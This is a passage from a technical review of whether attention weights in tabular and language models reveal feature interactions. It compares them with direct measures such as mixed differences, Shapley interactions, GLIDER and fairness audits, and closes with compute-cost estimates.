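| INCE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| T2G-Former | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| BDgraph | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

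The four neural networks' average scores across the datasets were close to 0.5, the score expected by chance. Training on up to 100,000 rows did not change this, although Dubbeldam and colleagues tested this on only two of the six datasets and did not tune the models. They conclude that nobody should use the learned interactions to interpret the data or the model.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. FT-Transformer matched the graph better than BDgraph did on the first causal dataset but scored well below chance on the second. Its scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across training runs, so retraining seems to reproduce a similar pattern of weights. That pattern may have little to do with the graph, since a stable but unrelated pattern could match a particular graph well or badly by luck.

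### What an edge in the graph means

The edges record dependence between features, which is different from non-additivity in a model's output. The difference is greatest in the normal datasets, where the best possible prediction of the target *y* is

$$E[y \mid x] = -\sum_j \frac{K_{yj}}{K_{yy}}\, x_j$$

Here *K* is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and $K_{yj}$ is zero if the graph has no edge between *y* and feature *j*. The formula assumes that every feature has a mean of zero, as in these datasets. The prediction is a weighted sum, so a model that learned it perfectly would have a mixed difference of zero for every pair of features. Half of the datasets therefore contain no feature interactions.

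The causal datasets contain interactions, but the edges in the causal graph don't reliably show which features interact. Suppose the target is −x₁² + x₂x₃ + x₃, one of the functions that Dubbeldam and colleagues used. Only x₂ and x₃ interact, but the graph joins any two features that cause the same feature, so it also joins x₁ to x₂ and x₃. It also joins features that share a hidden cause, because those features depend on each other in the data.

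Dubbeldam and colleagues set aside work on recommender systems, including AutoInt, because it concerns products of features, which they call "a different notion of feature interactions". They leave the functional form of the interactions to future work.

Training a model to predict a single target also does little to make it learn the rest of the graph. If x₀ is joined to x₁, and x₁ to x₂, a model that predicts x₂ needs only x₁, so the edge between x₀ and x₁ is real but doesn't help with the task. Dubbeldam and colleagues similarly note that the training loss rewards only prediction. They consider this a defect in the models because the developers present the learned graphs as explanations.

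That criticism is fair when someone uses attention weights to describe how features are related in the data. It doesn't show that the weights are wrong about the model, because if the model doesn't use the edge between x₀ and x₁, a faithful explanation should leave it out. BDgraph, by contrast, models all ten features jointly, and for the normal datasets it assumes the same kind of distribution that generated them. A fairer comparison would train an attention model ten times, with a different feature as the target each time, and build the graph from the target's attention weights.

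### How averaging affects the scores

FT-Transformer makes its prediction from the target's vector after the last layer. The other nine features' attention weights in that layer therefore have no effect on the output, but the average includes them. The default version has three layers with ten queries each, so for each head, 9 of the 30 sets of weights have no effect. The tuning also allowed a version with one layer, in which 9 of the 10 sets would have no effect.

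This can hide accurate information about the target. Suppose the graph has 12 edges, three of which involve the target. If the target's weights separated its three neighbours perfectly from the other six features, and all the other weights were random, the AUC would be only about 0.60, counting each pair in both directions as the averaged matrix does. Dubbeldam and colleagues do not give a separate score for the target's edges, so their results can't show how well the models identified its neighbours.

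Their rescaling of the weights adds another distortion. The weights from one query must sum to 1, so a feature with several true neighbours can't give them all weights close to 1. To correct for this, Dubbeldam and colleagues set each feature's weight on itself to zero and divided the other weights in its row by the largest of them. If the target gives two neighbours weights of 0.6 and 0.3, these become 1 and 0.5. But if another feature gives a weight of 0.1 to itself and to each of nine others, those nine weights all become 1. The neighbour with an original weight of 0.3 then ranks below nine pairs that had 0.1.

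Fi-GNN is also at a disadvantage because it has no node for the target. Dubbeldam and colleagues filled the target's row and column with zeros, which put all of the target's true edges at the bottom of the ranking. If four of the 12 true edges involved the target and Fi-GNN's other weights were random, its AUC would be 0.41. This may explain why it scored 0.41 on the first normal dataset with both 1,000 and 4,000 training rows.

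Dubbeldam and colleagues defend AUC as a forgiving measure because it depends only on the order of the weights. They averaged the weights over layers because FT-Transformer's developers had done so. However, those developers used the averages to rank the importance of single features, which is a more modest use of the weights than recovering a graph. T2G-Former's developers showed its first and last layers separately. Dubbeldam and colleagues give scores for only one way of combining layers and heads, so another way might recover more of the graph.

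### Predicting with only the true edges

Dubbeldam and colleagues also retrained the models with attention blocked between any two features that the true graph does not join. This usually improved predictions, especially with few training rows. The gains were largest on the first causal dataset, where the share of the target's variance that each model explained (R²) was:

| Model | 1,000 rows, all pairs | 1,000 rows, true edges | 4,000 rows, all pairs | 4,000 rows, true edges |
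|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Fi-GNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |

They take this as evidence that learning the right structure matters for accuracy. But restricting the model to the true edges also identifies the target's neighbours for it, and these contain all the information the other features carry about the target. Much of the gain could therefore come from selecting the right individual features. Blocking only the target's attention to features that aren't its neighbours would show how much the remaining edges add.

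Good predictions did not require an accurate graph either. On the second causal dataset with 1,000 rows, FT-Transformer's AUC for the graph was 0.38 and BDgraph's was 0.83, yet FT-Transformer explained 84 per cent of the target's variance and BDgraph 80 per cent. BDgraph can represent only linear relationships, which limits its predictions on such data. On the first causal dataset with 1,000 rows, TabPFN reached an R² of 0.720 without being given the graph, higher than any of the four models achieved with the true edges.

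### Finding informative features amid noise

Attention does better in tests of which individual features matter. TabNet, a model by Arik and Pfister, selects features in a series of steps. At each step it gives every feature a weight, and these weights form a mask. Arik and Pfister published pictures of the masks for synthetic datasets and noted that the model ignored irrelevant features. A mask has no weights for pairs of features, so even a perfect mask would not show whether the effects of two selected features interact or simply add.

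*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tested TabPFN, one of the pretrained models that Biloš and colleagues studied, on tables with two informative features and up to 510 random ones. The two informative features received the most attention in every reported test. They also stayed near the top when 35 per cent of the labels were wrong.

The ranking became less reliable when Hu and Ghelichi added features computed from the informative ones by non-linear functions. Among 512 features, a derived feature sometimes received more attention than one of the two originals, although TabPFN's predictions remained as accurate. The ranking may still have described the model correctly, because TabPFN may have been using a derived feature in place of an original. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, also ranked one of the originals below the top two when there were eight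 derived features. But anyone who assumed that the top two features had generated the labels would have been wrong, and Hu and Ghelichi warn that redundant features make the true explanatory variables hard to identify.

They also describe attention in TabPFN's middle layers as spreading across features "to discover feature interactions". They score the attention each feature receives but don't check whether any pair of features jointly affects the output, so their experiments don't test this claim.

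In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) extended TabPFN to tables with many thousands of columns. Their test was difficult, with only 50 rows and between 200 and 5,000 features, of which three, five or seven were informative. They ranked the features by the average attention from the label and counted how many of the informative ones ranked highest. Attention did about as well as the importance scores of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

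Their data generator, a function in the software library scikit-learn, can place each class in several separate clusters. The label may then depend on combinations of features, so these datasets could contain interactions. The test would not show whether attention weights reflect these interactions, because the weights can get a perfect score just by ranking the right individual features highly.

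Kolberg and colleagues had to switch off some of TabPFN's input processing before they could make this comparison. By default, the model groups several columns together and may add or remove some, so an attention weight does not correspond to a single column. Anyone who plots the standard version's weights under column names may therefore be mislabeling them.

Real cancer data gave Kolberg and colleagues no known answer to score the rankings against, so they searched the medical literature instead. Nine of the ten genes with the most attention had a direct link to breast cancer, but for a type of brain tumour, only one of the ten did. These counts would be more informative if compared with the same search for ten random genes. The researchers advise caution in applying the method to realistic biomedical data.

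These findings are compatible with those of Dubbeldam and colleagues, because separating two useful features from hundreds of unrelated ones is a different task from recovering all the dependencies among ten related ones. Attention from the label could be good at picking out useful features even in a model whose averaged weights reveal nothing about how related features depend on each other.

### Planting an interaction

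To test whether attention weights reveal interactions, one could write a function that contains an interaction and also contains pairs that might be mistaken for one. For example, suppose six features each take the value −1 or 1, x₆ copies x₅ in 90 per cent of rows, and the target is

$$y = x_1x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

Three of the pairs are especially useful:

| Pair | Relationship | Mixed difference in the function |
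|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | They interact but have no separate effects | 4 |
| x₃ and x₄ | Each has a separate effect, but they do not interact | 0 |
| x₅ and x₆ | They depend on each other in the data, but do not interact | 0 |

If attention weights measure interactions, the weights between x₁ and x₂ should be larger than those between other pairs. Large weights between x₃ and x₄ would suggest that attention weights measure the importance of single features, and large weights between x₅ and x₆ would suggest that they measure dependence between features.

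Before looking at the weights, the researcher would have to confirm that the trained model has learned the interaction, because if it had missed the product x₁x₂, a small weight between those features would be correct. Six features with two values each have only 64 combinations, so 64 predictions are enough to calculate every pair's mixed difference at every setting of the other four features. Because x₅ and x₆ differ in a tenth of the rows, all 64 combinations occur in the data, which avoids the problem of the female husband.

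It would also help to train the same architecture on a second target that replaces x₁x₂ with x₁ + x₂. If the attention weight between x₁ and x₂ is just as large in that model, the weight does not distinguish an interaction from two separate effects. Training both versions from several random starting points would show how much the weights vary between runs. The researcher should also decide in advance how to combine heads and layers, because with enough combinations, one will probably pick out the right pair by chance.

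*Arithmetic Feature Interaction Is Necessary for Deep Tabular Learning* introduces AMFormer, a model with additive and multiplicative attention, and uses synthetic data to test whether arithmetic interactions help a model learn. The results favour AMFormer, but they concern its predictions and how much data it needs, so they don't show whether its attention weights reveal the interactions planted in the data.

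Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran a test closer to the one described here. They gave TabPFN-2.5 a table with three independent features and the target *y* = *ab* + *c*, so *a* and *b* interact and *c* has a separate effect. The model has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention among features. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

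In the first layer, two of the heads had almost equally concentrated attention. On a scale from 0 (all the weight on one item) to 1 (weight spread evenly), one scored 0.22 and the other 0.24 or less. Switching off one moved the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either of the other heads in any layer, while switching off the other had almost no effect. The first layer showed the same contrast on a second dataset, where the target was the square of the sum of 50 features.

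Sharply focused attention therefore does not by itself show that the model depends on it. In attention between rows, though, focus and influence did go together. Biloš and colleagues found that the TabPFNv2 layer where making row attention uniform had so damaged accuracy also had the most concentrated row attention on all 49 of their datasets, with its largest weight averaging 0.925. In both studies, only an intervention showed whether the focused attention mattered.

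Gupta and colleagues did not examine which features the heads attended to, so their experiment can't show whether the influential head linked *a* with *b*. Checking this would be complicated because TabPFN-2.5 expands three features into seven columns, groups these into three blocks, and applies attention between the blocks. If *a* and *b* fall in the same block, the model might multiply them without any attention between them. The second dataset would not help, because every pair of its features interacts equally, so there is no non-interacting pair for comparison.

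The size of a head's effect also doesn't show whether the head contributes to *ab* or *c*, since removing either would move the predictions. Mixed differences could separate the two. With *a* and *b* set to −1 or 1 and *c* held fixed, the mixed difference should be close to 4 in the intact model. If switching off the head lowered this difference but left the effect of *c* unchanged, the head would be contributing to the product. One could then check whether the head's largest weight connects the blocks containing *a* and *b*.

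## Attention weights compared with direct measures of importance and interaction

On real data, researchers can compare attention weights with measures they calculate by changing the trained model's inputs and recording how its output changes.

### Rankings of single features

The best-known comparison of this kind favours attention. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, introduced FT-Transformer, which makes its prediction from an extra vector called the output token. This token attends to the features in every layer. Gorishniy and colleagues averaged its attention to each feature over all heads, layers and cases, and ranked the features by the result. They then measured how well this ranking agreed with permutation importance, and did the same for integrated gradients. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical:

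| Dataset | Features | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Helena | 27 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Jannis | 54 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| ALOI | 128 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Year | 90 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Microsoft | 136 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The differences on the first three datasets were within about one standard deviation, but attention did clearly better on Higgs, Year and Microsoft. Its average correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for integrated gradients.

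This does not conflict with the chance-level results that Dubbeldam and colleagues reported for FT-Transformer, because Gorishniy and colleagues used only the output token's attention and ranked single features.

All eight datasets contain only numerical features. Gorishniy and colleagues left out Adult, the paper's only dataset with categorical features, so the result may not apply to categorical features such as gender and relationship. Permutation importance can also make both relationship and marital status look unimportant if they carry the same information, because shuffling only one of them may barely reduce the model's performance.

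Even perfect agreement between attention weights and permutation importance would give no information about interactions between features. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. One model outputs their product, another outputs their sum, and each predicts its own target perfectly. Shuffling either feature raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2 in both models. The importance scores are therefore all the same, but the mixed difference, which measures interaction, is 4 for the product and 0 for the sum.

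*Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks* (Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues, 2020) compares attention-based importance with mutual information, random forests and ReliefF, which scores a feature by how well it separates similar cases with different labels. These measures describe the data or a different model, so agreement with them would support using attention to find useful features, but not to explain what the attention network relied on.

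### Mixed differences for every pair

Archipelago, the method that Tsang and colleagues built on mixed differences, has one part that detects interactions and another that scores them. The detector, ArchDetect, has to deal with the fact that a pair's mixed difference can depend on all the other features. It checks only two settings of those features, their actual values and their baseline values:

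$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{ij}(\text{actual})^2 + \Delta_{ij}(\text{baseline})^2\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the mixed difference for features *i* and *j*, divided by the distance between each feature's actual and baseline values. Squaring it prevents positive and negative interactions from cancelling out, but also removes the sign.

ArchDetect can miss an interaction because it tests each pair of features in only two settings of the other features. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂ when exactly one of x₃ and x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise, and that all four features are 1 in the actual case and 0 in the baseline. x₁ and x₂ interact only when x₃ and x₄ differ, but ArchDetect tests the pair only when x₃ and x₄ are both 1 or both 0, so it gives the pair a score of zero.

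Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions among more than three features do not depend on mixtures of actual and baseline values. This assumption is reasonable for text, where the baseline is a blank and a phrase like "bad terrible _ horrible" has no special meaning. It is weaker for tabular data, because the baseline for a feature such as gender is either another gender or an artificial vector.

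The second part, ArchAttribute, takes the output with only the chosen features at their actual values and subtracts the output at the baseline. Tsang and colleagues argue that non-additivity is right for detecting an interaction but misleading as a description of its effect. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's score by 2 alone and by 3 together. The mixed difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, although both words are negative, while ArchAttribute gives the pair −3.

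ArchAttribute is a sensible way to measure the total effect of the two words on the score. But that total includes their separate effects, so a fairness auditor who wants to know what the combination added needs the mixed difference. If the two words together lowered the score by 4, the sum of their separate effects, they would not interact, but ArchAttribute would still give them −4.

Tsang and colleagues evaluated their explanations partly by comparing them with human annotations of text and images, which tests whether the explanations are plausible. They also tested ArchDetect on functions with built-in products and logical rules. This test is more relevant here because the correct answer is known.

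### A Shapley interaction worked by hand

The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, averages a pair's mixed difference over every setting of the other features. It gives equal total weight to the settings with no other features present, those with one, those with two, and so on. With three features, each pair leaves only one other feature, so the index is the plain average of two mixed differences.

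Suppose an income model uses gender (*G*), relationship (*R*) and education (*E*). Each letter is 1 if the feature has the person's actual value and 0 if it has the baseline value. The log-odds are

$$f = R + E + 2GR + 2GRE$$

The eight possible outputs are:

| Features at their actual values | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Gender | 0 |
| Relationship | 1 |
| Education | 1 |
| Gender and relationship | 3 |
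| Gender and education | 1 |
| Relationship and education | 2 |
| All three | 6 |

With education absent, the mixed difference for gender and relationship is 3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 2. With education present, it is 6 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 4. The Shapley interaction index is therefore 3. The same steps give the other pairs:

| Pair | Third feature absent | Third feature present | Shapley interaction index | Shapley Taylor index | ArchDetect |
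|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and relationship | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 10 |
| Gender and education | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Relationship and education | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |

The pair of gender and education gets a positive score only because of the three-way term, 2*GRE*. The Shapley interaction index adds half of that term to each pair's score, while its variant, the Shapley Taylor index, adds a third. The variant's scores have the advantage of adding up to the prediction, which is 6 here, with 4 from the pairs and 2 from the separate effects of relationship and education.

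All three methods rank gender and relationship first here, but they can disagree. Suppose the mixed difference for this pair were 2 for graduates and −2 for everyone else. The Shapley interaction index would be zero, even though the two features interact in both groups. ArchDetect would give the pair a score of 4.

Archipelago's full procedure has a different drawback in this example. It merges overlapping pairs into one set, so all three features would share a single ArchAttribute score of 6. An auditor would learn that the three features act jointly, but not that gender and relationship interact most strongly.

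Computing exact Shapley interactions requires testing every combination of features, which becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs with about a thousand parts by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for those. *ProxySPEX*, also from 2025, fits decision trees to the model's outputs for partly masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Both were developed for language models and reconstructed the models' outputs better than methods that score each part of the input separately. They could miss important effects in a model with many weak interactions that matter only when added together.

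Integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients to pairs of features, uses second derivatives instead of removing features. It doesn't apply directly to networks with ReLU activations, such as AutoInt, because a ReLU consists of straight pieces and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

### Detecting interactions inside AutoInt

Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, looked for interactions in AutoInt without using its attention weights. Their method, GLIDER, works as follows:

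1. Take one ad record and make thousands of copies with randomly chosen features switched off. A categorical feature gets a vector of zeros, and a numerical one gets its average value.
2. Record AutoInt's log-odds for each copy.
3. Train a small feedforward network to predict those log-odds from the pattern of features that are on and off.
4. Find groups of features with large weights into the same hidden unit of the small network. These are the candidate interactions.
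5. Repeat this for 1,000 records and count how often each group appears.

The random switching makes the features independent in the copies, even if they are closely related in the original data. In the Avazu data, a website's identity and its category depend on each other, and the Fi-GNN heat map described earlier showed a large weight for them. GLIDER, however, should report them only if AutoInt's output depends on them jointly.

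GLIDER has its own weaknesses. It explains the small network, which may not capture everything AutoInt does. Two features can also feed the same hidden unit without interacting if the unit's input stays positive, because a ReLU is linear in that range. The count measures how often a group appears among the top candidates, not the strength or direction of its effect on the output.

Tsang and colleagues added the most frequent groups to other recommenders as extra features and found that predictions improved significantly. This suggests that the groups help predict clicks, but an interaction could do so even if AutoInt had not learned it. A more direct test would compute mixed differences in AutoInt for GLIDER's highly ranked groups and for randomly selected groups. Including the pairs with the largest attention weights would show whether attention identifies interactions as well as GLIDER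 does.

### Inputs that never occur

All these methods run the model on altered inputs, and some of those inputs may be impossible. Suppose one income model adds 1 to the log-odds of anyone listed as Husband or Wife. A second adds 1 only for men listed as Husband and women listed as Wife. If the data contain no female husbands or male wives, the two models make the same prediction for everyone in the data.

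With a male husband as the actual case and a female wife as the baseline, the mixed difference for gender and relationship is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 in the first model and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 in the second. The results differ only because the models give different outputs for male wives and female husbands, two combinations that never occur. An auditor who reported a strong interaction in the second model would be describing the function correctly, but that interaction would not affect any real applicant.

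The mixed difference can also depend on the baseline. With an unmarried woman as the baseline, and no bonus for unmarried people of either gender, the second model's mixed difference falls from 2 to 1, while the first model's stays at zero.

Attention weights avoid this problem because the model computes them for the actual person, without any baseline. An auditor using mixed differences can often avoid it too for features such as gender and occupation, by choosing four combinations that all occur in the data. For gender and relationship, "Own-child" and "Unmarried" would be safer values to compare than "Husband" and "Wife".

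### Selecting pairs for accuracy

Another approach is to build a model that learns which pairs to use, rather than test a finished model. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Beneficial Feature Interactions for Recommender Systems*, objected that attention-based recommenders keep every pair, however small its weight. Their model, L0-SIGN, selects which pairs of feature values to keep. For each one, a small network computes a vector from the two embeddings, and the model combines these vectors linearly into a prediction.

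Training minimises

$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} + \lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert_2$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability of keeping a pair and *z* contains the vectors computed for the pairs. The second term therefore charges the model for each pair it expects to keep, and the third discourages large vectors.

L0-SIGN's decisions don't have to sum to 1, so the model can reject every pair. A rejection is more informative than a small attention weight. If a version of the model simply adds up the pairs' results, rejecting all four combinations needed for a mixed difference guarantees that the two features don't interact across those values.

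Keeping a pair is less conclusive, because the small network can represent a non-additive function but can also learn to add two separate effects. Su and colleagues present a proof that L0-SIGN models the pairs it keeps as statistical interactions, but the proof relies on the pair function being non-additive, which training an ordinary network does not ensure.

Su and colleagues call one set of pairs more beneficial than another if the model predicts more accurately with it. This criterion is good for building a recommender, but it can select the wrong pairs for explaining an existing one. In their example, people use Gmail on workdays whatever the weather, but the days in the training data happen to be cloudy. A recommender might learn a combination of Monday and cloudy that makes its predictions worse. L0-SIGN is designed to leave that pair out, but a faithful explanation of that recommender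 must include it.

A biased interaction may be like the Gmail example if a model learned it from a small or unrepresentative sample. Selecting pairs for accuracy could then help build a fairer model but give an auditor no information about the original model. Redundant pairs can also make the two tasks differ. If relationship and marital status combine with education in much the same way, the penalty encourages L0-SIGN to keep only one of the two pairs, even though another model might use both.

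The same distinction applies to single features. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) compares feature selection methods, including FT-Transformer's attention, by how well new networks perform on the features each method selects. A high score for attention would show that the selected features were useful, but not that the original network used them in the way its attention weights suggest.

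### Learning an explanation from the weights

Other researchers use attention weights as raw material and combine them with further information. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply the idea behind integrated gradients to the weights themselves. They scale all the attention weights up from zero to their actual values and add up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

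Here *F* is the model's output, *A* contains all the weights, $A_h$ contains those of head *h*, and α runs from 0 to 1. A large weight gets a low score if the output doesn't change with it. Hao and colleagues used the scores to find the important heads in BERT and could remove the others with little loss of performance.

The method scores each connection between two inputs by how much the information passing along it contributes to the output. Although each score belongs to a pair of inputs, it doesn't measure their interaction, as the two small models from the section on arithmetic show. The first outputs 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, and the second outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) after giving each feature a weight of 0.5. When both features are 1, the connection from feature 1 to feature 2 gets a score of 0.9 in the first model, which has no interaction, and only 0.5 in the second, which has one.

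The path from zero is also artificial, because real attention weights always sum to 1. Along most of it, later layers receive mixtures that are smaller than any that occurred in training.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn how much weight to give each attention head in a language model. They remove parts of the text at random, record the effect on what the model generates, and fit a coefficient for each head so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts those effects. In the earlier example with two heads, averaging ranked feature B above feature A, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the removals showed that only the first head mattered, its coefficient would be close to 1 and the other's close to 0, and feature A would rank first, by about 0.6 to 0.4.

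The method performed about as well as methods that make many removals for every text, whereas simple averages of the weights were unreliable. This is some of the best evidence in favour of attention, because the removals show what the model depended on. It suggests that the weights contain useful information that averaging loses. However, the method scores each input separately, so the predicted effect of removing "not" and "good" together is the sum of the effects predicted for removing each word alone.

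Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trains a similar combination to match human judgement instead. For each token, the method, ExpNet, uses two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. One is from the token to the start-of-text marker, which BERT uses for its prediction, and the other is from that marker to the token. A small network turns these 24 weights into a probability that people would highlight the token as a reason for the label.

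Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The tasks were judging film reviews, spotting ungrammatical sentences and detecting hate speech. The scores below are F1 scores for agreement with human highlights:

| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random highlights | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
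| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks. On grammar, though, random highlights scored higher than all twelve established methods that Mihaila tested, so ExpNet's 31 per cent lead over the best of them is a poor measure of its value. It led random highlights by 21 per cent, and the lower end of its confidence interval was barely above the random score. ExpNet could also choose how many tokens to highlight in each text, while the established methods had to highlight a fixed number. On a measure that depends only on how the tokens are ranked, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

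Agreement with human highlights tests plausibility. Mihaila defends this test by arguing that removing words creates unnatural texts and that redundancy can hide a word's influence. Those are real problems, but ExpNet's own results show why human agreement can't replace faithfulness. In BERT's last layer, the weights from an ordinary token to the marker affect only that token's final vector, which the classifier doesn't use, so they have no effect on the prediction. Yet on hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only these weights scored 0.503 for agreement with human highlights, higher than the full method.

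ExpNet also learned only from texts that BERT had classified correctly. If BERT misclassified a comment because it mentioned a particular group, ExpNet might still highlight the words people would consider relevant, which would make the mistake harder to find.

### Finding biased predictions and choosing fair models

An explanation that describes a model imperfectly might still help a fairness auditor. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on hate speech detection. They applied 14 variants of explanation methods, including attention weights, attention rollout and attention flow, to BERT, RoBERTa and two larger language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

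For each comment that mentioned a race, gender or religion, they replaced the group with another one and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They treated a large change as a sign of a biased prediction. They then measured how strongly these changes correlated with the score that each explanation gave to the word for the group.

The best methods detected biased predictions well. For BERT, these were versions of occlusion, which removes a word and records the change in the output. For Qwen3, they were based on the length of a word's gradient vector. Attention did worse than these methods, but better than methods that averaged the entries of the gradient vector and so depended on getting the direction of a word's effect right.

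In one test on Qwen3, Wang and colleagues split 4,000 predictions into two halves by gradient length. Replacing the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 points in the other.

Occlusion had an advantage in this comparison because removing the word for a group is similar to replacing it. Auditors can measure the bias directly by replacing the word, so explanations are more useful for detecting bias when auditors don't know which words to replace.

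Explanations were much less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked up to seven versions of a model by how much importance the explanations assigned to words for groups. They compared this with directly measuring the effect of replacing those words in a separate set of comments. No explanation method consistently matched the direct measurement, and most were worse than a random ranking at picking the fairest model.

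They suggest that methods for reducing bias can also change how a model distributes importance, so scores from differently trained models are not comparable. This is a problem for Chang and colleagues' comparison of attention weights across four differently trained versions of FairInt.

Wang and colleagues also used the explanations during training to penalise the model for giving importance to the words for groups. Penalising attention weights reduced several kinds of bias in BERT without much loss of accuracy. But after this training, attention was substantially worse at detecting the biased predictions that remained, especially in models trained with an attention penalty. Occlusion and most of the methods based on gradient length still worked.

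The same thing could happen in an income model if its developers limited the variance of the attention weights, as Chang and colleagues suggest. An auditor would then need a measure that training had not targeted, such as the change in predictions when gender and another feature change together.

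## What attention scores cost compared with full self-attention and direct tests

Testing a pair of features directly takes extra runs of the model, whereas a model with attention computes its attention weights anyway. Saving compute is therefore the best practical argument for reading these weights. The strength of this argument depends on how much compute the attention layer and the direct test each require.

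### Counting the operations in an attention layer

Suppose one head attends among *M* features, with embeddings of length *d* and projections of length *d′*. Projecting one embedding takes *dd′* multiplications, and full self-attention does this three times per feature, for the query, the key and the value. Comparing every query with every key takes *M²d′* multiplications, and mixing the values takes the same number again:

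$$\text{full self-attention: } 3Mdd' + 2M^2d'$$

If only one feature serves as the query and attends to the other *M* − 1, the head needs one query projection, *M* − 1 keys and values, and *M* − 1 scores:

$$\text{single query: } dd' + 2(M-1)dd' + 2(M-1)d'$$

Without the constants, the costs are of order *Mdd′* + *M²d′* and *Mdd′* + *Md′*. In AutoInt's first layer, *d* is 16 and *d′* is 32. The table uses those sizes for the 39 features of Criteo and for a larger model with 1,000 features:

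| | 39 features, full | 39 features, one query | 1,000 features, full | 1,000 features, one query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1,521 | 38 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| Multiplications to project | 59,904 | 39,424 | 1,536,000 | 1,023,488 |
| Multiplications to score and mix | 97,344 | 2,432 | 64,000,000 | 63,936 |
| All multiplications | 157,248 | 41,856 | 65,536,000 | 1,087,424 |

On Criteo, using a single query cuts the number of scores 40-fold but the number of multiplications only 3.8-fold, because the head still projects the keys and values of 38 features. With 1,000 features, it cuts multiplications about 60-fold, because computing scores and mixing values then make up nearly all the computation in full self-attention.

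Regrouping the matrix products would further reduce the multiplications needed for a single query. Multiplying the query and key matrices together in advance avoids projecting each key, and mixing the embeddings before applying the value matrix means projecting one mixture instead of 38 values. One query on Criteo then takes 1,984 multiplications. The same regrouping reduces full self-attention to 78,624, so the single query again takes about 40 times fewer.

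FairInt, the framework that attends from an estimate of the sensitive attribute, uses embeddings of length four. In the usual order of operations, its single query would need about a quarter as many multiplications as full self-attention on Adult and about an eleventh as many on Diabetes. Chang and colleagues used one query to isolate bias, not to save time, and they report no timings. Their model also has to run the network that estimates the sensitive attribute. If that network's first layer had 64 units, like the plain network they used on Adult, that layer alone would need 3,328 multiplications, compared with 2,240 for a head of full self-attention with projections of length four.

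Using one query takes less computation than full self-attention because it leaves most pairs of features unscored. In Criteo, it scores 38 of the 741 pairs. That is reasonable for someone who cares about one sensitive attribute, but it leaves out combinations such as fitness and income, which can act together as a proxy for age.

### AutoInt's size and speed

Song and colleagues presented AutoInt's small size as one of its advantages. Excluding embeddings, the model had about 39,000 parameters on Criteo, while its strongest competitor, the Compressed Interaction Network (CIN), had 1.9 million. They also measured run times on all four of their datasets and found AutoInt comparable to two efficient models, DeepCrossing and NFM. CIN took much longer, which they thought might make it impractical in industry.

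AutoInt is only about a tenth smaller than CIN when embeddings are included. Criteo has 998,960 distinct feature values after preprocessing, and each has an embedding of 16 numbers, so both models store about 16 million embedding parameters on top of their other parameters.

Scoring and mixing features also account for a minority of AutoInt's computation. One prediction on Criteo takes about 2 million multiplications, counting all three layers, two heads and the residual connections, and 29 per cent of them are for scoring and mixing. The projections in the second and third layers need more multiplications than those in the first because they receive longer vectors, of length 64. Within a head, scoring and mixing take more multiplications than the projections only when the number of features exceeds one and a half times the length of the incoming vectors, which is 24 features in the first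 layer and 96 in the later ones.

### How production models now combine features

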